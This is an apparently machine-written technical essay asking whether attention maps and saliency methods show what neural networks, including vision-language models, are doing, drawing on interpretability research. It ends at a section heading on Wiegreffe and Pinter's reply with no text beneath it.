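# Does knowing where a model looks tell us what it is doing?

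## What it means to say where a model looks

Neural networks that answer questions about text or images take in their input as many small pieces, and researchers have several ways to measure which pieces matter to an answer. Localization evidence is any such measurement. It identifies a part of the input, or of earlier text, as the place a model is using. The result is usually a heat-map. For example, someone shows a model a photograph of a road junction and asks for the name on the street sign. The model answers "Mill Lane", and a program colours the photograph by attention or importance, with the sign in red. Most viewers conclude that the model read the sign.

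Researchers disagree about whether a map of where a model looks shows what it is doing. Some treat the map as a record of reasoning, some deny that attention weights explain answers, and some accept a location only after an intervention has confirmed it. "Looking" is a figure of speech, since the whole image is available to the model at every step and nothing like an eye moves across it. Only a set of numbers varies, and different maps display different numbers.

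### Tokens, patches and layers

Most of these systems are transformers, a network design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for translation. A transformer works on tokens, which in text are words or fragments of words. It replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state. Within a layer, attention moves information between positions, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the last position into probabilities for the next token, adds one token to the text, and starts again.

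Transformers take in images, like text, as a sequence of tokens. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut a picture into square patches and treated them as words. A picture of H by W pixels gives HW/P² patches, each P pixels wide. A vision-language model joins such an image encoder to a language model. In Qwen3-VL, an open family of these models, a small network called a merger compresses each two-by-two block of image features into one visual token, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). An image of 896 by 896 pixels becomes 784 visual tokens, the count that *VTCBench* (2025) gives. In the previous generation, *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains, these vectors are simply placed in the language model's context like the embedding of any other token.

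Each of the 784 tokens corresponds only loosely to a square 32 pixels wide, because the encoder's own attention layers span the whole picture. By the time the vector for the street sign reaches the language model, it can hold information from elsewhere in the scene, and the vector for a patch of brick wall can hold information about the sign. A map over visual tokens therefore shows positions in a sequence, and the information stored at a position may have come from another part of the picture.

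### From attention weight to contribution

Every layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel. Qwen3-VL-8B has 36 layers of 32 heads, 1,152 in all, by the count of Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*. A head computes three vectors from each hidden state: a query, a key and a value. To update position *i*, it takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position *j* it can see, divides by the square root of the key's dimension *d*, and applies the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. Those shares are the attention weights. The head's output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight:

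$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

(A learned matrix then maps the result back to the width of the hidden state. Most analyses, and the arithmetic below, fold this matrix into the value vector.) If three positions score 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Queries and keys alone determine the attention weights, but a token's contribution to the output also depends on its value vector. A token with weight 0.9 and a value vector of size 0.1 adds a vector of size 0.09 to the output, while a token with weight 0.1 and a value vector of size 5 adds one of size 0.5. An attention map would highlight the first token and leave the second almost blank, even though the second contributes more than five times as much.

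This happens in BERT, an early transformer for text. Earlier work had found that BERT's heads put very large weights on the separator token between passages, and that changing those weights did not affect its predictions. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) explained why in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* by measuring the size of the weighted vector. It stayed small because separators with larger weights tended to have smaller value vectors (a rank correlation of −0.69).

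Vectors can also cancel, so their direction matters as well as their size. In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Cirone (2026) therefore multiply the attention weight by the value vector's size relative to the output and by the cosine of the angle between the value vector and the output. The resulting scores sum to 1 and can be negative. Suppose the two value vectors above point in opposite directions. The output then has size 0.41, the lightly attended token contributes 1.22 times that amount, and the token with 90% of the attention contributes −0.22 times that amount. To test the measure, they deleted the tokens that each candidate score ranked highest and checked how much worse four language models predicted text. They excluded the tokens best known for receiving heavy attention while contributing little. The full product performed best, followed by attention weights multiplied by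 size, then raw attention weights.

Those tokens are attention sinks, positions that receive large weights whatever the query. Softmax helps explain why a model would need them, because a head's attention weights must add up to 1 even when it has nothing useful to retrieve. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that across five open language models, the value vector at the sink was between 5% and 30% the size of a typical one in the same head. *See What You Are Told* (2025) describes sinks in images too, where some tokens receive high attention despite being unrelated to the words in question. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, counted an image token as a sink if it received at least 100 times an even share of the attention and lay outside the object the question was about. In seven of ten vision-language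 models, sinks received between a quarter and four fifths of all attention within the image.

Zhang and colleagues then altered the sinks' keys so that the sinks no longer drew heavy attention. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the most-attended image token had almost never fallen on the object in question; after the edit, it did so in 47% of images. Yet accuracy changed by at most three points in the four models where the edit removed strong sinks. A reader of the original attention maps would have thought the model was attending to blank wall while it answered correctly. The Gemma-4 models are an exception, since their image sinks carry values of ordinary size and dominate the output of their layers. Attention weight alone therefore does not show how much a token contributes to the output.

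### Scores that run from input to output

An attention weight belongs to one head in one layer. Bastings and Filippova (2020) point out in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that the vectors a head attends to may already mix several inputs. Attribution methods instead cover the whole computation, scoring each pixel or token by its effect on a chosen output. A saliency map shows these scores for an image, and a token attribution gives them for text.

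In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed the gradient of the score for a class, such as "dog", with respect to every pixel and drew its magnitude, so a bright pixel is one where a small change would move the score a lot. Another method, input times gradient, multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value. Bastings and Filippova call the first measure sensitivity and the second saliency, because a model can be sensitive to changes at a position where the actual input contributed little.

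Leave-one-out perturbation removes an input and records how far the output falls. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) does this with images, covering parts of a picture and observing how the classifier's output changes. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced relevance propagation in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. The method starts with the output score and passes it backward layer by layer. Fixed rules divide each unit's share among the units that fed it, and the total at every layer equals the original score (*What is relevant in a text document?*). Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) note in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that the original rules are equivalent to multiplying the input by the gradient, apart from a scaling factor and some adjustments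 for numerical stability.

Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, begin from a baseline input *x′* that stands for absence, often a black image. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from baseline to input and multiplies by the distance travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t\,(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

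The scores add up to *f(x)* − *f(x′)*, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

These methods can give different results even for a function of one variable. Take *f(x)* = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*), an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, which rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At *x* = 2, with a baseline of 0, the curve is flat, so the gradient and input times gradient are both 0. Setting *x* to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the leave-one-out score is 1. Integrated gradients also gives 1, because the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the rest, and the average slope of one half times 2 is 1. The results differ because the gradient measures the effect of tiny changes near the present input, while leave-one-out measures the effect of removing that input.

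Shrikumar and colleagues use nearly the same function to show how leave-one-out can fail. If *x* is the sum of two inputs, each equal to 1, deleting either one lowers *x* from 2 to 1 but leaves the output unchanged. Both inputs therefore score zero, although deleting both would lower the output to 0.

| Method (baseline 0) | One input, *x* = 2 | Two inputs of 1 each |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 and 0 |
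| Input times gradient | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

If a junction has two identical signs, a leave-one-out map could show neither, because removing one leaves the other for the model to use. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists this among the known weaknesses of removal methods, which treat inputs as independent. Covering a sign with a grey rectangle also makes a picture unlike any in training, and the score may fall for that reason alone.

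Integrated gradients also have a blind spot. With a black baseline, an exactly black pixel scores zero whatever the model does, because the formula multiplies by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. On a white sign with black lettering, only the white around the letters can receive credit. Some disagreements between methods have no right answer. When the output is the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, integrated gradients give all the credit to the 1, while a rule from economics that averages each input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added gives each half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two methods "somewhat subjective".

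Some vision-language models learn through reinforcement learning to crop or zoom into the image while they reason. The model specifies a region, and software cuts it out and adds the crop to the context as more visual tokens. These requests are a different kind of evidence about where a model looks, because they appear in its output and don't have to be inferred from its internals. They show that the model received those pixels again, but not whether any later step used them.

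### Four claims about one street sign

Suppose a head in layer 22 puts most of its attention weight on the sign's tokens when the model answers "Mill Lane". That is a claim about where the head looks, and an attention map is enough to establish it.

The model's answer depends on the sign's lettering if changing the lettering would change the answer. The photograph might also show a shop called Mill Lane Bakery, and the model might take the name from the shopfront while one of its heads attends to the sign. A researcher can test for dependence without an attention map by changing the sign to "Oak Street", leaving the bakery alone and asking the model again.

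A claim about route is about which components carry the information from the sign to the answer. Showing that the answer depends on the sign does not establish such a claim. The image encoder may have copied the lettering into the tokens for the wall beside the sign, and other heads may read it from there. The answer would then depend on the sign but not on the head in layer 22. Testing a claim about route requires intervening inside the model, for instance by activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run into another.

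Gandikota and Bau's work on comic strips shows that evidence of where a model looks can differ from evidence of how information reaches its answer. They asked Qwen3-VL-8B about each of six panels in turn and scored every attention head by how much it attended to the panel in question. When the model narrated a strip freely, the attention of the top 100 heads also moved from panel to panel in step with the text. Gandikota and Bau call this tracking correlational, and they then forced the same heads to attend to a chosen panel. The answer described that panel 83.1% of the time, against 16.7% by chance, and forcing randomly selected heads did not redirect it. These heads can therefore determine which panel the answer describes, but steering them does not establish that the model needs them when nobody interferes.

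A claim about operation describes what the model does with the information. A model shown a street sign could produce "Mill Lane" by transcribing the letters, by recognising a familiar sign as a whole, or by making out "Mill L" and supplying the most common ending. All three methods could use the same pixels and attention heads and produce similar maps. Testing the model on a sign with an invented name, such as "Mill Lorp", would help distinguish them.

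### Faithful and plausible

The map with the street sign in red convinces people because they would have looked at the sign themselves. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately represent the process behind the model's output. If the model got the name from the bakery, this map is plausible but unfaithful as an account of the answer. A map with the shopfront in red would be faithful, though it would look like a mistake.

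An explanation can be useful without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with it because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but the highlights would reflect nothing of how the model decided. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of the explanation or human-supplied labels. This excludes the popular check of measuring what share of a map falls inside a hand-drawn box around the object. That check would count against Sundararajan and colleagues' map for a photograph of a butterfly because the map also highlighted the leaf, which a classifier may well use.

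The same caution applies to the cleaned maps of Zhang and colleagues. The maps are more plausible now that the peak lands on the right object, but the better argument for the cleaning is that removing attention from the sinks hardly changed the answers.

Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heat-map as a claim about which parts of the input matter, which may be false. If it is true, erasing the highest-ranked parts should change the output, and keeping only those parts should preserve it. These tests again raise the problem of gaps and unnatural inputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) states that nobody can observe the decision process directly, so every test of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions, and verdicts can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will find a strictly faithful explanation. They suggest that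 researchers ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task and kind of input, and whether that is enough for the intended use.

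## The view that location reveals reasoning

Researchers who treat a map as a record of reasoning rely on an analogy with human vision. People's eyes resolve fine detail only near the centre of gaze, so they move three or four times a second and take in visual information during the pauses, called fixations. To read a street sign, a person has to look at it, and cannot read the shopfront at the same time. Henderson, Shinkareva and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting Cognitive State from Eye Movements*, argue that what people understand and remember of a scene depends closely on where they look. If a neural network also has to select from its input, the places it selects should tell us something about what it is doing.

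### From gaze to task

Just and Carpenter (1980) made the link explicit for reading with their eye-mind assumption, quoted in *Feedback beyond accuracy*, that a reader's eye stays on a word for as long as the reader is processing it. If so, the position of a fixation shows what the reader is processing, and its length shows how long the processing takes. *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2* advises caution with both inferences. A longer fixation may mean harder mental work, or only that the viewer likes the flowers in the picture.

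Alfred Yarbus (1967) gave the classic demonstration that gaze changes with the task. According to *Advancing eye movement analysis through compositional modeling*, he had one participant look at the painting *An Unexpected Visitor* for three minutes under each of seven tasks. The tasks included judging the family's wealth, estimating people's ages and remembering their clothes, and the participant's pattern of gaze differed from task to task. DeAngelus and Pelz later repeated the experiment with 17 observers and measured the differences.

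Yarbus gave people a task and recorded where they looked. Reading a model's reasoning off a map of where it looks requires the reverse inference, from gaze to task, which is harder. In an invented example, people estimating ages fixate on faces 60% of the time, and people memorising clothes do so 50% of the time. The task affects gaze, but if both tasks were equally likely beforehand, a single fixation on a face raises the probability that the person is estimating ages only to about 55%. Henderson and colleagues point out that real eye-movement measures also overlap heavily between tasks, even where the averages differ.

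Greene, Liu and Wolfe (2012) tested whether a viewer's task can be inferred from their eye movements. Observers viewed photographs for ten seconds each while memorising the picture or answering a question about its decade, the people in it or their wealth. A classifier then tried to identify the task from summary measures, such as the number and average length of fixations and the share of the picture they covered. *Convolutional neural networks can decode eye movement data* (Cole, Kuntzelman and colleagues, 2021) gives the classifier's accuracy as 25.9%, where guessing would give 25%. The classifier could identify the picture and the observer at rates above chance, but not the task. Human judges who inspected the scan paths also failed to identify the task.

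Borji and Itti (2014), in *Defending Yarbus*, reanalysed the same recordings with another classifier and identified the task 34.12% of the time. They also collected new data from 21 observers, who viewed 15 scenes under Yarbus's seven questions. On the new data, they identified the task 24.21% of the time, against a chance level of 14.29%. Both results are statistically significant, though the classifier was still wrong about three times in four on the new data. Cole and colleagues list two further reanalyses of the Greene recordings, one by Kanan and colleagues, who reached 37.9%, and one by Haji-Abolhassani and Clark, who modelled clusters of fixations as a sequence and reached 59.64%. The recordings did contain information about the task, and how much of it researchers could recover depended on the measures and the classifier.

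Henderson and colleagues did better still, with 12 people who searched scenes, memorised scenes, read text or moved their eyes over rows of blocks laid out like text. Their classifier picked the right task about 75% of the time, against 25% by chance. Text and photographs call for different eye movements, so the fairer comparison is between searching and memorising, which both used photographs. Accuracy there was 83% in the first session, against 50% by chance, although everyone did the tasks in the same order, so tiredness may have helped to separate them. The classifier used only the number and duration of fixations and the size of the jumps between them, not where people looked. The result therefore shows that these features carry information about the task. Henderson and colleagues expect that adding location would improve accuracy.

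In all these experiments, the classifier was trained on examples of a few known tasks and then chose among them. Someone who concludes from a heat-map that a network is comparing two objects has neither a list of possible tasks nor examples of each.

### Attention as a series of glances

The comparison with gaze suits some networks better than others. It suits the early attention models for visual question answering, the task of answering free-form questions about pictures, because those models had very few paths from the picture to the answer. Yang, He and colleagues (2015), in *Stacked Attention Networks for Image Question Answering*, built one that consults the picture twice. A convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, turns a picture into a 14-by-14 grid and gives each of the 196 regions a vector *v*. Another network turns the question into a vector *u*⁰, the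 first query. Each attention layer *k* compares the current query with every region, applies softmax to get attention weights *p*, and adds the weighted mix of regions to the query:

$$p^k = \mathrm{softmax}\big(w^k \tanh(W^k V + Q^k u^{k-1})\big), \qquad u^k = u^{k-1} + \sum_i p_i^k v_i$$

Here *V* holds all the region vectors, the network learns *w*, *W* and *Q*, and the formula omits constant terms. After two layers, a classifier chooses the answer from *u*², which written out is

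$$u^2 = u^0 + \sum_i p_i^1 v_i + \sum_i p_i^2 v_i$$

This sum is a good argument for reading the maps, because the picture affects the answer only through *u*², and a region with almost no weight in either layer adds almost nothing to it. The network also keeps every entry of a region vector between −1 and 1, which limits how much a lightly attended region can add. In other models, a lightly attended token can still have a large effect if its value vector is very large. There is no such guarantee in a modern vision-language model, which has over a thousand attention heads.

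In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the network is asked what is sitting in the basket on a bicycle. The first layer's attention spreads over the bicycle, the basket and the dogs in it. The second layer's narrows to the dogs, and the network answers "dogs". Yang and colleagues call this multi-step reasoning. On COCO-QA, a set of questions derived from image captions, adding the second layer raised accuracy from 60.7% to 61.6%, and further layers brought no improvement. This fits their interpretation, but the gain is small and could also come from the second layer's additional parameters.

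The sum also contains the question vector, so the network can answer from the wording alone. On a larger set of human-written questions, a network that received no picture answered 48.8% correctly, and the stacked network answered 58.7% correctly. On yes-or-no questions, they answered 78.2% and 79.3% correctly. A map for a yes-or-no question may therefore accurately show where the network attended but have very little to do with its answer. Yang and colleagues also reviewed 100 mistakes. In 42 of them, the network attended to the right region but still answered wrongly, and in 22 it attended to the wrong region. The other 36 had ambiguous answers or faulty labels.

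If attention maps record something like human reasoning, we might expect them to resemble maps of where people look. Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, collected such maps from about 800 online workers. Each worker saw a blurred picture, a question and its correct answer, and sharpened parts of the picture by rubbing them with the mouse. The researchers asked workers to sharpen only as much as someone else would need to answer the question. A second group answered from the partly sharpened pictures and got 78.7% right, compared with 80.0% on the originals, so the sharpened regions held nearly everything a person needed.

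Das and colleagues then ranked the cells of each map by attention and correlated the rankings with those from the human maps. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. They compared the stacked network and the more accurate hierarchical co-attention network with a program that predicts where people look when they view a picture without a question to answer.

| Map compared with the human maps | All human maps | Human maps without a central tendency |
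|---|---|---|
| Stacked attention network | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| Hierarchical co-attention (question level) | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| Prediction of free viewing | 0.497 | −0.063 |
| Another person's map | 0.623 | – |

The free-viewing program, which never received the question, agreed with people almost twice as well as either network that received it. Most of its lead came from its focus on the middle of the picture. People tend to ask about central objects, and an artificial map that always peaks in the centre reaches a correlation of 0.458 with the human maps. Das and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with only the human maps that had no positive correlation with the central map. The free-viewing program's correlation then fell below zero, while the better network's stayed slightly positive, so that network's attention followed the question to some extent.

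Das and colleagues concluded that the networks do not seem to look where people look. They also noted that the more accurate network agreed with people slightly more, which is encouraging for the view but rests on a handful of maps from two models. Neither result shows whether the maps are faithful, because if a network used a method unlike a person's, even a faithful map would match the human maps poorly. The workers who made the human maps already knew the answer and were marking evidence for someone else, so their marks may not show how they would have found the answer themselves.

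### Grad-CAM

Many networks of that period had no attention layer to display. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, offered a way to draw a map for any convolutional network, and it became a standard tool. Inside such a network, each layer produces a stack of feature maps. Feature map *k* is a coarse grid, with a value *A* at row *i* and column *j* that shows how strongly the network detected feature *k* there. The user chooses an output *c*, such as "dog", with a score *y* before the softmax. Grad-CAM computes how much that score would change with a small increase at each cell of the last convolutional layer, and averages this gradient over all *Z* cells to get one weight per feature:

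$$g_{c,k} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A^{(k)}_{i,j}}$$

It then adds up the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight, and replaces negative values with zero:

$$L_c = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k g_{c,k}\, A^{(k)}\Big)$$

Suppose one feature has a value of 3 over a dog and a weight of 0.4 for the output "dog", while another has a value of 4 over a cat and a weight of −0.1. The sum is 1.2 over the dog and −0.4 over the cat, so the map shows only the dog. The program then enlarges the map, which is a 14 by 14 grid in the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, and lays it over the picture.

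The averaging can hide features that matter. If a feature raises the score on the left of the picture and lowers it equally on the right, its weight is zero and it does not appear on the map, however much the score depends on it. To check the maps against the network's behaviour, Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 pictures and recorded how far the score changed. The rank correlation between those changes and Grad-CAM was 0.254, which is weak, though higher than the 0.168 to 0.220 for the earlier methods they compared. Grad-CAM for a question-answering network without attention had a correlation of 0.136 with Das and colleagues' human maps.

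The maps do change with the output the user chooses. When Selvaraju and colleagues asked a network for the colour of a red and yellow fire hydrant, the map for "red" covered the red body, the map for "yellow" covered the yellow cap, and the map for "yellow and red" covered the whole hydrant. But the user gets a sensible map for each answer, including those the network did not give, so a sensible map is not enough to show that the network reasoned from the correct evidence. In another experiment, they altered a picture of a dog and a cat very slightly, so that the network gave "airliner" a probability above 99.99%. The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, fell to about 10⁻²⁰, yet the map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. Selvaraju and colleagues count this as robustness, but it also means that a map can locate the right object when the network's answer does not reflect it.

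Selvaraju and colleagues got their most useful result from a network they trained to tell doctors from nurses. Its maps concentrated on faces and hairstyles, and it was mistaking female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors. The training pictures came from an image search in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of pictures the same. Test accuracy had been 82%, and the retrained network scored 90% on a more balanced test set.

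### The horse classifier and its source tag

The best-known success of this kind is the discovery that an image classifier recognised horses by a line of text. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared a deep neural network with an older type of classifier based on Fisher vectors, which summarise local image features statistically. Both were trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 pictures, and both scored well on horses. Maps drawn with relevance propagation highlighted the horse and rider for the neural network, but the lower left corner for the older classifier. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag in that corner naming their source, and nobody had noticed that the tags were distinctive to horse pictures.

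Lapuschkin and colleagues then cut the tag out of horse pictures, which significantly weakened the older classifier's evidence for "horse" but hardly changed the neural network's decision. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

The problem is named after Clever Hans, a horse that became famous around 1900 for supposedly being able to count. A classifier of this kind passes its test because the test pictures contain the same accidental feature as the training pictures, so its accuracy doesn't reveal the fault. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that a map can expose the fault from a single picture. This is the strongest practical argument for the view, because the map led people to a cause they had no other reason to suspect.

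However, the editing, not the map, established that the classifier depended on the tag. The tag was also unusually easy to interpret, because text in a corner has nothing to do with the shape of a horse. If the answer depends on the tag, the classifier is not recognising the animal in those pictures. We learn much less about the operation from a map that highlights the horse itself, since the network could be using the outline, the saddle, the rider or the texture of the coat.

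The neural network with the sensible horse maps also used a shortcut, treating padding at the edges of a picture as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers had added the padding because the network needed square inputs, and in aeroplane pictures it was mostly plain blue sky. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed the shortcut when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye. They found it with a program that groups similar maps across the whole dataset, and confirmed it by changing the padding, which strongly affected the network's output.

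### Whether maps help people predict a model

If a map shows people how a model reasons, they should be able to use it to predict what the model will do. Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues tested this in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (2018), using 280 online workers and the hierarchical co-attention network from Das and colleagues' comparison. Each worker saw one question, such as "What time is it?", paired with 100 pictures. Some workers predicted whether the network would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. Some received feedback after each of the first 50 pictures, and workers were scored on the last 50. Some also saw an attention map, a Grad-CAM map or a chart of the network's confidence in its top five answers.

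Feedback made workers much better at predicting what the network would do. Without it, they correctly predicted success or failure 62.66% of the time, only a little better than the 58.29% they would have got by always guessing success. Feedback added 13 percentage points. It also raised their accuracy in predicting the network's exact answers from 21.27% to 51.11%, well above the 31.43% they would have got by always naming its most common answer to the question. The workers had learned the network's tendencies, such as answering "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the picture and describing the time as "daytime".

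The maps made no statistically significant difference, whether workers saw them with feedback, without feedback or only during training. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried the task themselves, they found it easy to see nonexistent patterns in the explanations.

This result is strong evidence against the idea that people can infer a model's reasoning from a map, but it does not show that the maps contain no information about failures. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also trained small networks to predict failures. A network given the question and ordinary image features was right 65% of the time, while one given the question and the Grad-CAM map was right 73.14% of the time. The maps therefore contained information related to failure that the workers did not find. Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps helped people with an easier task. They showed 54 workers maps from two classifiers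 that had given the same correct answer, and on average the workers rated the more accurate classifier as more reliable. Comparing two models is a different skill from predicting one model's next answer. The prediction study also used only seven questions and a single network, so it cannot rule out a modest benefit with other questions or networks.

### The same inference in current work

DataRobot, a machine-learning software company, gives its customers maps for image models. Its documentation page *Attention Maps* says they show which areas a model uses when it makes a prediction. It suggests looking for models that rely on the background, or that use only the healthy parts of a diseased leaf. This is sensible advice, and the source tag was found in a similar way. But the page also offers the map as an answer to "why did the model predict what it did?", explaining that "the algorithm saw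 x in this region". A coloured patch on a leaf does not identify *x*, which by the page's own account could be yellow discoloration, a curled edge or a shadow.

A newer version of the claim, from research on long chains of thought, uses changes in attention over time as evidence. In *Reflect to Inform*, Lv, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that vision-language models attend less to the image as their reasoning text grows longer. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to write a marked passage of reflection in which it re-examines the picture. Average attention to the visual tokens declines steadily in the original model but rises sharply during the reflection in the trained one. In the caption to their plot, they describe the rise as "proving that the mechanism actively triggers a re-examination behavior". In one example, attention is at first spread over the background, and the model gets the colour of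 a dustpan wrong. During the reflection, attention concentrates on the dustpan and the model corrects its answer.

Genuine re-examination would produce that sequence, and after training, accuracy rose from 76.4% to 83.8% on V\*-Bench, which tests small details in high-resolution pictures. But attention could also rise because the reflection is full of words about the picture. Gandikota and Bau found, in a related model, that some attention heads follow whatever part of an image the model is describing. The training encouraged such words, because part of the reward came from a text-only language model that judged, without seeing the picture, whether each reflection read like a fresh inspection that gained new visual detail. The higher accuracy does not rule out this explanation, because the training also rewarded correct answers directly, and the model could have improved at reading the picture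 the first time. To separate these explanations, someone would have to remove the image during the reflection and see whether the corrections stop.

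## The view that attention weights do not explain answers

Anyone who takes rising attention as proof that a model re-examined a picture assumes that attention weights show what the model is using. In 2019, two groups of researchers tested that assumption on networks that process text and found it unreliable. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, made the best-known case against it. Their argument has three premises:

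1. If attention weights faithfully explain an answer, they should agree with other measures of which words matter.
2. If attention weights faithfully explain an answer, very different weights should produce a different answer.
3. In widely used text models, attention weights often fail both tests.

They conclude that the attention weights of these models do not, in general, explain their answers.

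### Different weights, same answer

Jain and Wallace's main model reads a text with a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that goes through the words in order, once in each direction, and computes a hidden state at every word. The hidden state at one word can therefore hold information from the whole text. A single attention layer gives each position *t* a weight *α*, and the output layer turns the weighted sum of hidden states *h* into a prediction. For a yes-or-no task, leaving out a constant term, the prediction is

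$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t s_t\Big), \qquad s_t = \theta \cdot h_t$$

where the network learns *θ*, and *σ* turns any number into a probability. Jain and Wallace trained such models to judge the sentiment of film reviews, sort news by topic, find drug side effects in tweets, diagnose diabetes and classify anaemia from hospital notes, answer questions about passages, and decide whether one sentence follows from another.

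They first ranked the words of each text by attention, by gradient and by leave-one-out score, and compared the rankings with Kendall's *τ*, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews from IMDb, the average *τ* was 0.37 between attention and gradients and about 0.30 between attention and leave-one-out. A *τ* of 0.37 means two rankings put about two thirds of word pairs in the same order, compared with half for unrelated rankings. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, the *τ* between attention and gradients was only about 0.1.

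Jain and Wallace acknowledge that noise among the many unimportant words could lower these figures. But the same noise affects gradients and leave-one-out scores, and in every task except sentence inference those two agreed with each other better than attention agreed with leave-one-out. Jain and Wallace tried a simpler model that processes each word separately before the attention layer. The *τ* between its attention and gradients was about 0.65 on both the film reviews and the newsgroup posts, so the low agreement seems to come mainly from the recurrent network, which mixes information between words.

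To test the second premise, they kept the hidden states fixed and searched for new weights *α′* that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged:

$$\max_{\alpha'} \ \mathrm{JSD}(\alpha', \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat{y}(\alpha'), \hat{y}(\alpha)\big) \le \varepsilon$$

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights that fall on entirely different words. TVD, the total variation distance, is simply the change in probability when the task is yes-or-no. The limit *ε* was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. (The full search looked for several sets of weights at once and also pushed them away from one another.)

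For many texts, the search found weights that differed from the original ones almost as much as possible. In one negative film review, the original attention highlighted "waste" and the new attention highlighted "was", yet both gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. Randomly shuffling the weights changed that prediction by a median of only 0.006. In hospital notes from patients with diabetes, however, changing the attention changed the prediction substantially, probably because a few words in such notes are very strong evidence.

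This insensitivity can arise because the output depends on a weighted average of the scores *s*. If every position in a review has a score between −4.8 and −4.4, any attention weights will give a probability between 0.008 and 0.012. A recurrent network can produce such scores by encoding its prediction in all the hidden states. In work that Bastings and Filippova summarise, Mohankumar and colleagues found that the hidden states of these networks are very similar. After they trained networks to keep the states more distinct, erasing heavily attended positions changed decisions more easily.

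### How many weights must go before the decision changes

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used an easier test of attention. They asked only whether the weights correctly rank the hidden states entering the attention layer by importance, regardless of how those states relate to the original words. Their models classified reviews by rating and questions by topic, with five or ten classes. Serrano and Smith set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the model's decision changed.

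Removing the most-attended item usually affected the output more than removing a random one, which is some evidence that attention weights reflect importance. But in the models compared here, which attended to whole sentences, usually ten or fewer per text, neither removal changed the decision in 84% to 90% of texts across four datasets. Part of the reason may be redundancy, since a question about sport can mention sport in several sentences.

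Serrano and Smith then removed items from the top of the ranking downward until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared ranking by attention with ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. In ten of the 16 models that mix information between words, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals in over half of the texts. In all 16, it needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. The test gives the gradient some advantage, because the gradient measures the effect of changing a weight and the test changes weights. Still, the attention ranking often failed to find the smallest set of items whose removal would change the decision. In models that attended to hundreds of words, removing a large share of them often left the decision unchanged.

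When Serrano and Smith left out the part of the model that mixes information between words, it took far fewer removals to change the decision, and attention generally ranked the items at least as well as gradients did. This agrees with Jain and Wallace's result for their simpler model.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

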